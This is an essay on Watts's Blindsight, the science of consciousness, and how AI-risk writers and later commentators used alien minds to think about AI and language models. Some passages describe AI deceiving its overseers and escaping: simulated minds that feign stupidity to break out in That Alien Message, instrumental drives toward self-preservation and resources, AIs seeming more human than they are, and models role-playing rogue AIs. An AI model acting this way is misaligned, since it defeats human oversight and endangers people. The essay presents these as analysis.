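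The sharpest idea in the novel concerns what a scrambler would make of human radio. Sascha asks Keeton to imagine receiving it for the first time. The signal is too orderly to be natural. A relative or an ally would send something useful, and even an enemy's messages might give away its plans. But human broadcasts are full of remarks such as "I really enjoyed him" and "They hate us for our freedom." The scrambler finds nothing in them that it can act on, however long it works at them. It infers that someone has dressed up nonsense as a message to make the receiver waste time and energy. No friend would do that, so the signal is an attack. A greeting cannot clear up the mistake, because it would only be more of the same. (A language without "I," like Delany's Babel-17, might have seemed less hostile.)

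This reverses the premise of Freudenthal's plan for a cosmic language, which relied on a listener who wanted to be taught. But the reasoning leaves out the obvious possibility that the messages were meant for somebody else. Talk about feelings is also useful to an enemy. A scrambler could learn, without ever feeling fear, that people who say they are frightened are more likely to run away. Rorschach seems to have learned something similar, since it answers "That's sad" when it hears that some people have no parents.

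The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Watts, Peter* states as fact that the visitors have come to find and contain a plague of self-aware noise, and that their message to humanity is "Shut up." This is a fair account of what Sascha believes, but James points out that the theory may be wrong, and nothing in the novel confirms it.

### Half a brain, and a vampire

When Keeton was a child, surgeons removed half his brain to stop his epilepsy. Afterward he felt little for other people and learned to pass as normal by watching and copying them. At eight he badly injured some bullies who were beating up a friend, and one of them called him a zombie. As an adult he summarizes experts' work, which he does not understand, for people who understand it even less, and he describes himself as a Chinese Room.

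Keeton sees jointed limbs around the ship before anyone has met a scrambler. The second biologist, Robert Cunningham, thinks that part of Keeton's brain worked out the creatures' shape from Rorschach's architecture, and that this knowledge could reach his awareness only as a hallucination. Keeton is also sure that the ship's soldier, Amanda Bates, is planning a mutiny. The commander tells him that she is not, and that he has been reading his own opinions into other people because he believes he has none. Keeton is conscious, since he is lonely and ashamed and treasures a letter from his father, but he knows very little about what his own mind is doing.

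The commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire. In the novel, vampires were a human subspecies that ate other humans. The sight of right angles gave them seizures, and they died out after people began putting up buildings. Geneticists have brought them back for their extraordinary skill at spotting patterns. Watts told Knych that each character represents a different type of consciousness, and that vampires live in something like a permanent dream. Dreamers experience what happens but don't notice that it is absurd, and they mostly watch themselves act.

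Near the end, it appears that the ship's computer may have been commanding the crew through Sarasti all along, because people dislike taking orders from machines. Keeton escapes alone. Over the decades of his journey home, he hears music disappear from human radio and suspects that vampires are taking over. He thinks he may soon be the only sentient being in the universe, then admits that he cannot prove he is sentient, since a good enough zombie would have written the same memoir.

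Watts returned to this doubt in the sequel, *Echopraxia* (2014), set about a decade later. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, some soldiers have given up self-awareness because they fight better without it, and people called Bicamerals have linked themselves into hive minds with the trappings of a religion. The novel also hints that Keeton's story is a forgery the aliens made to manipulate humanity. If so, the aliens themselves supplied almost everything readers have learned about scramblers.

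### Sarasti's argument

Sarasti argues against consciousness while attacking Keeton. He has just shown that Stretch and Clench keep solving problems at their usual rate while he poisons them with oxygen. Then he drives a blade through Keeton's hand. Keeton is so absorbed by the pain that he misses a second threat behind him, which burns his back.

The argument starts with how much people do without awareness. Drivers get home with no memory of the turns they took, pianists play worse when they think about their fingers, and solutions to hard problems turn up after a night's sleep. People may need awareness to learn such skills, but machines learn without it. Awareness also takes time and energy that a rival could put to better use. Evolution should therefore often produce intelligence without consciousness, and may remove consciousness from a species that has it. Humans seem to be an exception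 only because they have never had serious competition. Sarasti compares them to flightless birds on a remote island.

James objects that if consciousness were so harmful, natural selection would have eliminated it. She is told that selection keeps whatever beats the existing alternatives, even if it isn't the best design. This is correct biology, but it weakens Sarasti's argument as much as hers. If evolution can leave a useless and wasteful consciousness in humans for half a million years, it could have left one in the scramblers too.

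The evidence for unconscious skill is mixed. Watts likes the case of Kenneth Parks, a Toronto man who drove across town in his sleep and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. A jury acquitted him. Watts told Knych that Parks cleaned up the mess after the killing, but Parks in fact drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed someone. Sleepwalkers mostly carry out familiar routines, such as driving a route they know. Some remember dreaming, so they may not be unconscious in the way a scrambler is.

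Sarasti says that when a person decides to move a finger, the signal is already "halfway down your arm." He is referring to experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who found in 1983 that brain activity starts to build up about half a second before such a movement. But Libet's volunteers reported deciding about a fifth of a second before they moved, and a signal takes about a fiftieth of a second to travel from brain to hand, so no signal had started down the arm at the reported time of the decision. Watts also cites evidence that the brain decides seven to ten seconds ahead. In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues correctly predicted which of two buttons people would press about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Such a weak signal may be an early leaning and not a decision.

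As *Blindsight* was going to press, a study reported that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them. Watts added it to his notes as "very timely experimental support." In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the test with 399 people and found no advantage for unconscious thought.

Nobody knows how much energy consciousness uses, because no experiment has separated its share from the rest of the brain's consumption. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Concentrating on a task adds only a few percent to the brain's consumption, since most of the energy goes to work that continues regardless. Sarasti is right that awareness is slow. A startled person blinks within a few hundredths of a second and probably takes about a third of a second to become aware of the cause. That makes the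 reflex about ten times faster, not a hundred times as Sarasti claims. But a blink is a fixed response, and a creature can have both fast reflexes and slow thoughts, as people do.

### Seeing without knowing it

The novel is named after a real condition. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, receives most of the signals from the eyes. Damage on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field, although the eyes still work. Some signals reach other parts of the brain through smaller pathways, and a few patients can use them.

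Lawrence Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues described the classic blindsight patient, known as D.B., in 1974. Surgeons had removed part of his right visual cortex, and he could not see anything in most of the left half of his visual field. When the researchers asked him to guess, he pointed quite accurately at spots of light and told horizontal lines from vertical ones and X's from O's, while insisting that he saw nothing. His results astonished him. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) studied a man who had lost the visual cortex on both sides. They asked him to walk down a corridor without his cane, and he steered around boxes and other objects without being aware of seeing them.

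Both men did this because somebody asked them to. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block discusses a thirsty patient with a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field. The patient doesn't reach for the glass because he doesn't know it is there, even though his brain may have registered it.

Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey (2007) measured this gap in a patient called G.Y. They asked him 200 times whether a faint pattern had appeared in his blind area, and let him bet a large or small amount on each answer. He was right about 70 percent of the time. Anyone who knew that would make the large bet every time, because it wins more than twice as often as it loses. G.Y. made the large bet on only 48 percent of his correct answers. Caution about losing money may explain some of this, but he seems to have had little idea when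 he was right.

A scene in Watts's novel fits these findings rather well. Magnetic fields inside Rorschach blind Szpindel, and he shouts at Bates to throw him something. He almost catches the battery she throws. His unconscious vision could guide his hand, but he thought of the test because he was fully conscious and knew about blindsight.

Blindsight patients therefore show that useful vision can occur without awareness, but their vision is worse than normal, and they rarely use it unless prompted. They are also poor evidence that losing experience causes these deficits, because the damage also removes the ability to report and reason about what is there. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that facts about his blind area occur to him without any visual experience. In that one respect he would be something like a scrambler, but no one has found such a patient.

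### Experience, self-awareness and self-models

A newborn in pain presumably feels it without thinking of itself as the one feeling it. Phenomenal consciousness does not require self-awareness, the knowledge that one's experiences and thoughts are one's own. Both differ from self-modeling, in which a system tracks its own state and uses that information, as a machine does when it monitors its battery.

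Watts uses "consciousness," "sentience" and "self-awareness" almost interchangeably, and so do summaries of his novel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, for example, attributes the aliens' speed to their lack of consciousness and humans' relative slowness to self-awareness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more careful in *Being You* (2021). As Mirina explains, he distinguishes how conscious a creature is, what it is conscious of, and its sense of self. He divides the sense of self into awareness of one's body, viewpoint, will, life story and place among other people.

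Most of Sarasti's complaints concern the self. He attacks the inner voice that takes credit for decisions and the brain that wastes resources modeling its own modeling. A creature could lose all this and still see red or feel heat. The novel's main clue about the scramblers also concerns self-awareness. James once asked Stretch which objects were in a window, and it listed them but left out the scrambler. Keeton later decides that Stretch took the question to be about what it was aware of, and that it was not aware of itself. If he is right, Stretch was aware of the other objects and lacked only self-awareness.

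The scramblers almost certainly need self-models, even though Sascha says that "no other circuitry monitors" their planning circuitry. A creature that escapes from a cell must keep track of where its arms are, what it has already tried and what its captors know about it. It also benefits from noticing when a line of thought is unproductive. Watts can reasonably say that none of this requires experience, but then some of the recursion that Sarasti calls a waste is useful, and the scramblers must have it too.

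### Possible jobs for consciousness

Watts told Knych that he tests any proposed function of consciousness by asking whether he can imagine an unconscious system doing the same thing. He has always been able to, except for appreciating beauty. But a dialysis machine cleans blood without a kidney, and that does not show that kidneys do nothing. Likewise, the test shows that some other system could do the job, but not how human brains do it or which way of doing it evolution is more likely to find.

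The psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed the global workspace theory, in which consciousness has a clear function. Many specialized processes in the brain work at the same time without awareness. These processes compete, and the brain broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, so that memory, speech and planning can work on it together. The theory defines consciousness as this broadcast.

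An experiment by Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene (2009) fits this idea. They flashed digits too briefly for volunteers to see. The volunteers did better than chance at a single step, such as judging whether the digit was more than five, but not when they had to add two before judging the result. Unconscious processes may therefore be bad at passing the result of one step to the next, which scramblers would have to do in every proof.

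Watts objects that the theory explains how information moves around the brain but not why any of it feels like something, which is the "hard problem" of consciousness. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the broadcast is useless. If a broadcast always comes with experience in brains like ours, then evolution produced the two together.

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella has proposed that consciousness settles conflicts over the muscles we can control. People never feel their pupils adjusting to light, but they are aware of holding their breath under water, when the urge to inhale conflicts with the effort not to. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist, thinks that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to control that attention, and that this model is why people believe they have an inner experience. If he is right, some self-modeling is useful enough to justify the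 resources it uses.

Other theories give Watts more support. Mirina notes that David Rosenthal argued in 2007 that consciousness has no significant function. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, not on what the system does. In principle, a network in which signals only run forward could behave exactly like a person and have no experience. Scramblers would then be possible, but they would perhaps need much larger networks than conscious beings with the same abilities. Larissa Albantakis and colleagues (2014) let simple simulated creatures evolve to catch or avoid falling blocks. Harder versions of the task tended to produce more integrated networks, because a small network with feedback can perform the same task as a much larger one without it.

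Supporters of the workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed to test them against each other, and the Cogitate Consortium published the results in 2025 in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity toward the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the front of the brain held only some of the information about what people saw. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image lasted, but the team did not find this. Each theory got some other predictions right.

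The experiment tested where and when brain activity matches experience, not what experience is for, so it neither supports nor refutes Watts. But it does mean nobody can yet answer him by citing an established theory.

### From possible to likely

Watts's scramblers plan, learn and deceive without conscious experience. The idea is coherent, and no known fact or accepted theory rules it out. Readers who assume that a brilliant alien must have an inner life therefore need a reason. Computers that prove theorems make the idea easier to accept, although engineers built them and nobody can check whether they feel anything.

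It is much harder to argue that such minds are likely, or that they are the normal result of evolution, as Sarasti claims. That would require knowing what consciousness does, what disadvantages it has, and how easily the same abilities can evolve without it. The only species known to have built a radio is conscious. One case is very little evidence, but it does not favor Sarasti. Watts points out that orangutans recognize themselves in mirrors more reliably than chimpanzees, which have larger brains for their size, and suggests that cleverer animals may be losing sentience. He admits that humans don't fit this pattern and that there may be no pattern. Mirror recognition tests only self-awareness, and an animal that fails the test may still feel pain.

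Watts calls the novel a thought experiment. In his notes, he writes that most people assume the benefits of consciousness must outweigh its drawbacks, since evolution would otherwise have removed it. He thinks they are probably right, but adds that the dodo could have made the same argument a thousand years ago.

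## How writers on AI risk used alien minds, 1990s to 2024

In early 2009, Watts recommended a new first-contact story by Eliezer Yudkowsky to readers of his own blog. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that people wrongly expect intelligent machines to think like humans, and he often used aliens to explain the mistake.

The link between science fiction and worries about AI goes back at least to Vernor Vinge. Campbell had told him that nobody could write a superhuman character, and in a 1993 essay Vinge argued that smarter-than-human minds would bring a future different in kind from anything before it. Yudkowsky quoted Vinge in "Staring into the Singularity," written in 1996 when he was a teenager. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) analyzed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's.

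### Running another mind on your own brain

In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with screen aliens who have two legs and a nose and speak good English. He offers a mock defense of them, arguing that an intelligent species must start with four legs and free two of them to use as hands, and that it needs a nose because nobody would mate with a creature without a face. But he is more concerned with aliens' minds than their bodies. He argues that even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker from about the year 2000. He found the Americans in *Psycho* (1960) stranger than most aliens on television.

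Yudkowsky blames the way people predict one another. Nobody can work out a human brain neuron by neuron, so we make our own brain imitate the other one. To guess what an angry neighbor will do, you set up a faint copy of his anger and beliefs, and your own machinery for anger produces the prediction without your knowing how it works. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference. It works because the neighbor has the same machinery. Our ancestors never had to make detailed predictions about a mind that lacked it.

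The method fails for emotions that the predictor lacks. Yudkowsky imagines an alien with no sense of humor watching the Marx Brothers. Even a better joke would not make it laugh. He tells readers not to pity the alien, since they have "never antled," a verb he made up for some experience humans can't have.

Yudkowsky (2006) gives the evolutionary reason why humans share this mental machinery in a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. If the genes are independent, only 1 individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Natural selection can do little to favor an organ that works so rarely, so complicated organs evolve only where nearly everyone already has the earlier parts. People therefore differ in details but share a basic design. This argument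 depends on parents mixing their genes, so it doesn't apply to computer programs, and Yudkowsky writes that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

He also cites evidence that people in every culture express emotions with the same faces. Psychologists now dispute this. In 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to see a threat in the gasping face that Westerners read as fear. But empathic inference depends more on shared mental machinery than on shared facial expressions.

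Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that we can predict another brain only by imitating it. People also predict things by working out their goals. After the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996, he wrote that he had figured out its priorities and avoided giving it anything concrete to calculate toward. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses his account to make a different point. Kasparov had declared in 1989 that no program would ever beat him, and in 1997 he lost a match to an improved Deep Blue, which had neither his intuition nor any passion for chess. So he could predict a nonhuman opponent without imitating it, but that was enough to win only while the opponent was weaker than he was.

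### The woman in the torn dress

Old pulp magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky suggests that the artists treated the woman's sexiness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and so never considered whether a giant insect would desire her. The probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy, mistaking a fact about one's own state of mind for a fact about the thing one is thinking of.

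Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their supplement that this is a guess about the artists. An artist could have painted torn dresses because they sold magazines, without having any opinion about what insects like.

The draft continues with an imaginary illustrator who is told that a male bug should want female bugs. The illustrator replies that the bug would soon notice how soft human skin is, and could re-engineer its own tastes to match. But a bug that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. The illustrator has only moved the human preference from what the bug wants to what it wants to want. People reason the same way when they expect a clever machine to see that its goal is cruel and replace it.

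A 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gives Yudkowsky better evidence than the covers. Their volunteers said they believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But after reading stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, they tended to retell the stories or answer questions as if God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group showed the same tendency, though more weakly, when the stories were about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimeter of the Earth. The stories may have encouraged this, since a story has to describe events one after another. This tendency is a problem for novelists too, because a reader can accept that a character has an alien mind and still picture a person.

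In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky calls natural selection a "Real Alien" and uses it to answer people who argue that any mind able to build complicated machines must have something like emotions. Natural selection built eyes and wings without feeling anything. Biologists used to predict it by imagining themselves in its place, and some expected predators to limit their own breeding so as not to run out of prey. But a predator that held back would usually leave fewer descendants than one that didn't, so restraint would tend to disappear. Yudkowsky recommends evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, as practice for anyone who wants to anthropomorphize less.

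Natural selection isn't a mind, and the 2006 draft places it outside the region of minds, in a wider space of "optimization processes." Natural selection shows that complicated design doesn't require emotions, but it is very slow, so a skeptic could still believe that a fast planner needs them. Deep Blue is a better counterexample because it found excellent moves within minutes, though only in chess.

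Yudkowsky thinks some novelists have written real aliens. He praises Jack Vance and recommends *City of the Chasch* (1968), in which humans who have long served an alien species believe they are its larvae. He also mentions Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974), whose aliens die if they don't regularly bear young, so their civilizations keep outgrowing their planet and collapsing. In both novels, readers can learn why the characters behave so oddly. He objects to aliens who are "conveniently incomprehensible" and do whatever the plot needs, an objection that would also apply to Miéville's Weaver.

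### Aliens who eat their children

Yudkowsky (2009) tried to write such aliens himself in *Three Worlds Collide*, the story that Watts recommended. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human ship meets crystalline, insect-like aliens who may have a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. The children can talk, and they scream as the adults eat them.

The ship's expert on alien psychology explains how the aliens came to eat their children. Their ancestors began farming crystals when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and they kept everybody's young together in pens. Each parent did best by adding more young, but the tribe couldn't feed them all, so more survived if the adults ate some of them early. A parent who hid a child would have benefited while harming the rest of the tribe, and the tribe punished such parents as traitors. The biologists' self-restrained predators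 had no such punishment. Honor and friendship later evolved from the emotions behind it, so the aliens' word for "good" means "to eat children."

The humans understand most of this within a day, because a program translates the aliens' archive with an estimated 70 percent confidence, but understanding does not bring the two species closer to agreement. When an officer asks whether they could persuade the aliens, whom the crew calls Babyeaters, that they are wrong, the expert warns that success might be worse, because the Babyeaters have no idea of forgiveness and would hunt one another to extinction. The Babyeaters are almost the reverse of Lem's ocean, since their reasons are clear and the humans still find them unbearable.

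The Babyeaters also write science fiction, and nearly all the aliens in it eat their own children. In some of their stories, wise elder aliens explain that no species could become civilized without doing so. Like the pulp artists, the Babyeater writers mistakenly assume that aliens would value what their own species values.

A second alien species, the Superhappies, can't bear suffering and is much more powerful than the humans. It intends to alter all three species so that humans no longer feel pain and everyone eats only children who have never become conscious. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending" humanity gives in, and in the "True Ending" the crew blows up an inhabited star system to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, many readers preferred the Normal Ending. If the story was meant to show that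 human values are worth a terrible sacrifice, it didn't persuade those readers.

In a comment on Watts's post *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, one reader didn't believe the story's translation, because the crew that managed it couldn't make sense of economic data from its own ship. Another replied that the story is a thought experiment and needs the translation to work. This defense is fair, but it means the story isn't evidence about whether contact would be easy.

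In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky reversed the roles by making humans the quick, clever minds. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about seven weeks they have sent 4,194,304 bits, which form a single frame of a film. The next frame comes ten years later. People work out from these pictures that they live in a simulation and that the beings outside it are not very intelligent. They pretend to be stupid, get access to the aliens' internet, and pay someone outside to mix the contents of some vials, which form tiny machines. The plan takes half a billion years on Earth and three days outside, so the ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens.

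The story makes it easy to imagine how helpless a slow mind would be against a fast one. But readers also understand why the prisoners want to escape, because the prisoners are human. Yudkowsky himself says we can't use empathy to predict whether an AI would want the same, so he needs a separate argument that it would.

### What Bostrom took from the magazine covers

Near the start of *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's passage about pulp magazine covers that showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. He adds that an AI could be far less human than any space alien, because it need not share the motives that evolution gives living things. After that he argues almost entirely from philosophy.

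One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn any number of moral truths and still want only paperclips. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because he also argues that a strong enough desire could outweigh any motivation that came from beliefs, or that a machine might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

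Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about pain as most people do, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. When planning ahead, he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. The man is fictional, like the bug-eyed monster, but Bostrom only needs to show that the description makes sense, and an invented case is enough for that.

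Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, gives a way to predict a mind without imitating it. He asks what would help with almost any goal, and his answers include staying in existence and gaining resources. Even a machine that wanted just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources after making them, so that it could keep checking that there were 32. This assumes that the machine loses nothing it cares about by checking. The method predicts what a machine will seek, but not the particular steps it will take.

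*That Alien Message* lacked this argument. The prisoners' wish to escape feels natural because they are human, but an AI with almost any goal might have a practical reason to escape too. Bostrom took an example of a mistake from science fiction, and his argument would be just as strong without it. The same is true of Yudkowsky's essay. The later book version, *Humans in Funny Suits* from Read the Sequences, leaves out the torn dresses and keeps the rest of the reasoning.

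### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky himself had warned against arguing from stories. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he mentions advanced AI, people bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They don't believe the films, but they treat them as if the events had really happened on some other planet.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a story can't express uncertainty. An author can't give the hero a 30 percent chance of having a titanium sword and a 20 percent chance of having a crowbar; the author has to choose one. A complete plot contains many such choices. Yudkowsky treats the future in *The Matrix* as a claim of about 100 bits, as specific as one particular sequence of 100 coin tosses. Even 98 bits of evidence, each halving the possibilities, would leave four. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix*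 has skipped nearly all the work of narrowing the possibilities.

Yudkowsky once made the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much smarter, someone mentioned a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist.

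His own stories need the same caution. He could fairly say that the Babyeaters only illustrate how values depend on a species' history, and that the real argument is in the biology. But *That Alien Message* also shows a complete takeover, from the first pictures to the tiny machines. A reader who remembers it may find such a takeover more likely, though the story is no better evidence for one than *The Terminator* is.

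An economist commenting on *Humans in Funny Suits* also objected that a general warning not to assume aliens are like you is very weak advice. A warning about your judgment when drunk is more useful because you know when to worry. Yudkowsky's theory does offer some guidance on when to worry about aliens. The error is likely when people predict an alien's behavior by imagining themselves as the alien, and less likely when they reason from how it was made or what it has done. But the theory doesn't identify which human traits a particular alien will lack.

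In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that writers might know they can't create real aliens, and sensibly settle for "hypothetical humans" altered in one or two ways. His example was the three-sexed species in Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*. Another commenter replied that the essay was about a bias and that nobody there was a television critic. That explains the essay's purpose, but Aaronson's point still implies a limit on what fiction can teach. Writers can use an altered human to show what follows from one difference, but they can't use this method to portray a mind that differs in everything at once.

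A mind that differs from ours in even one way can be hard to write. A commenter observed that people without a familiar trait are easier to imagine than people with an extra one. *Star Trek*'s Vulcans are supposed to have suppressed emotion and gained logic, but another commenter complained that the typical Vulcan acts like a human and then objects that this isn't logical.

### Dangerous and worth caring about

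Yudkowsky and Bostrom used aliens mainly to explain why AI might be dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares this concern in *Gentleness and the Artificial Other* (2024), where he says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. But he thinks a new kind of mind could be much more to us than a "tool" or "competitor".

Carlsmith finds a better model in *My Octopus Teacher*, a documentary about a diver who visits a wild octopus every day until she reaches out and touches his hand. The diver had little to fear from the octopus. The aliens in the film *Arrival* are much more powerful than the humans, but Carlsmith sees the same gentleness when a scientist holds up a board with the word "human" on it and an alien writes something back.

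Carlsmith contrasts these films with *Grizzly Man*, Werner Herzog's documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as if he were with people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the opposite problem with AIs, that they will wear human costumes. Developers train them to seem human, and the AIs may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

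In *Grizzly Man*, Werner Herzog sees nothing in the bears' faces except indifference and a bored interest in food. Joe Carlsmith thinks this goes too far, since bears are very probably sentient. He notices something similar in writing about AI risk, where the paperclip maximizer is described as an empty machine, so that being killed by it sounds like being killed by a factory. Some such machines might be conscious. The scramblers in Peter Watts's *Blindsight* kill without feeling anything, but Carlsmith warns against assuming that everything that kills us must be like them, since enemy soldiers also have fears and anxious mothers.

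He doesn't try to establish which AIs would be conscious, and he gives no rule for when gentleness and safety conflict. They conflict less often than it may seem. For example, Treadwell refused to put an electric fence around his camp, and a fence might have protected him without anyone having to decide that bears feel nothing.

### Who had read what

Some of the links between this fiction and writers on AI risk are well documented. Yudkowsky cites Vinge's 1993 essay, discusses one of Vinge's novels, and names the books by Vance and by Niven and Pournelle. But he uses their aliens as examples of something he already believed. He was writing about the differences between human and AI psychology in 2001, and nothing in his 2008 essay suggests that he got the idea from these aliens.

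Carlsmith's essay links to *Humans in Funny Suits*, and the next essay in his series links to the first part of *Three Worlds Collide*. The fiction he discusses at greatest length is on film.

The documented connection between Watts and Yudkowsky begins with the novelist responding to the AI researcher's fiction. Watts praised the Babyeaters as "radically cool," and Yudkowsky put another line from the same post at the top of the contents page for *Three Worlds Collide*. A reader of Watts's blog thought that the Superhappies' unconscious children resembled the aliens in *Blindsight*, but the resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky drew on the novel. *That Alien Message* resembles Forward's *Dragon's Egg*, in which fast minds also overtake slow ones within days, but it doesn't mention Forward. The evidence for a link to Forward is no stronger than the evidence for one between the Berserkers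 and the paperclip maximizer.

The most ambitious books appear least in the record. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay *Humans in Funny Suits* recommended *Blindsight* and Lem's *Eden*, but the essay mentions neither, and Stapledon doesn't appear in it or in Bostrom's argument. These omissions are weak evidence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom hadn't read these authors, since people who write about AI seldom list the novels they grew up with.

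## Language models described as alien minds, 2022 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Bostrom first used aliens to explain machines that nobody had built yet. By the end of 2022, millions of people were talking to ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People soon compared such models to monsters and aliens, which is slightly odd because the models learn nearly everything from human writing.

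### The shoggoth's mask

The shoggoth came from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, which *Astounding* published in 1936, the year before Campbell became its editor. Shoggoths are shapeless masses of living slime that grow eyes and limbs as they need them. Creatures called the Old Ones bred them as slaves and controlled them by hypnosis, until the shoggoths developed minds of their own and rebelled.

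Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traces the earliest known picture of a language model as a shoggoth to a Twitter user called Tetraspace, who posted it on December 30, 2022. *Meme in AI*, a mailing-list post, describes two monsters side by side. One is labeled "GPT-3," after the OpenAI model, and the other, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF," wears a small smiley-face mask. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they liked. The joke is that this training makes the model pleasant to talk to but no less alien.

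According to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a recognizable image of something inhuman and incomprehensible. Tetraspace told the *New York Times* in 2023 that the picture meant only that the model's true nature might be unknowable, not necessarily that the model was evil or sentient.

Elon Musk posted a version in February 2023 that got about 72,000 likes before he deleted it, as Lambert recounts in a lecture on the picture's history. In the lecture, which accompanies his RLHF Book, Lambert suggests that the picture is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models. He also describes people who treat a chatbot's lapses as glimpses of the monster. In early 2023, for example, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" could set off bizarre replies. These replies probably came from a gap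 in training rather than a hidden personality. The strings were in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever in its training text, so it had never learned what to do with them.

The picture also leaves out the part of Lovecraft's story that best fits language models. His shoggoths have "no voice save the imitated accents of their bygone masters," which fairly describes a program that learned to talk from human writing. The Old Ones are barrel-shaped and part vegetable, but the narrator decides that "they were men," much as Jarvis does with Tweel.

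### Chatbots and scramblers

Other readers thought of Watts's *Blindsight*, whose aliens are intelligent but not conscious. In *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts*, the reviewer at Classics of Science Fiction wonders whether Watts, if he had written the novel in 2026, would have made the fluent English of Rorschach, the alien object, the work of a language model. The reviewer thinks anyone used to ChatGPT would assume so. Rorschach and chatbots both learned English from what people said to one another, and their fluency doesn't prove that either experiences anything.

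But the crew of the *Theseus* would have trouble catching a chatbot with the tests they used on Rorschach. A good current model would very probably notice that "annoying cousins" has two meanings, and it would ask about a made-up word. Scramblers act to survive and protect their relatives, whereas a language model has no relatives or evolutionary history of its own. Scramblers also find human talk about feelings so useless that they take it for an attack, while a language model has learned from huge amounts of such talk.

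Watts has been more interested in what chatbots imply about people. In The Science in the Fiction's *Peter Watts in conversation with Justin Gregg part 2*, he suggested that humans may not have general intelligence and may be "even dumber" than language models, citing flat-earthers as evidence. He also told Knych that it is trivial to write a program that models what someone else is thinking and how they will react, so this ability cannot explain why anything is conscious. By that reasoning, a chatbot's correct guess about its user's mood is not evidence that the chatbot has moods. But Watts wouldn't dismiss the theory that all matter, including rocks, is slightly conscious, because he had no better theory to offer. Neither of these remarks about consciousness commits him to the view that chatbots, like the scramblers in *Blindsight*, are intelligent but not conscious.

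### Twenty questions with no object

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and DeepMind, wanted a way to describe chatbots without treating them as people. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest that a chatbot plays a character. Its developers begin each conversation with a short text describing a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text in the way its training makes most likely. In human writing, a helpful assistant usually gives helpful answers, so the model does too. If the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the model may play the rejected lover instead. It can also play a rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself, because it was trained on science fiction with many such characters.

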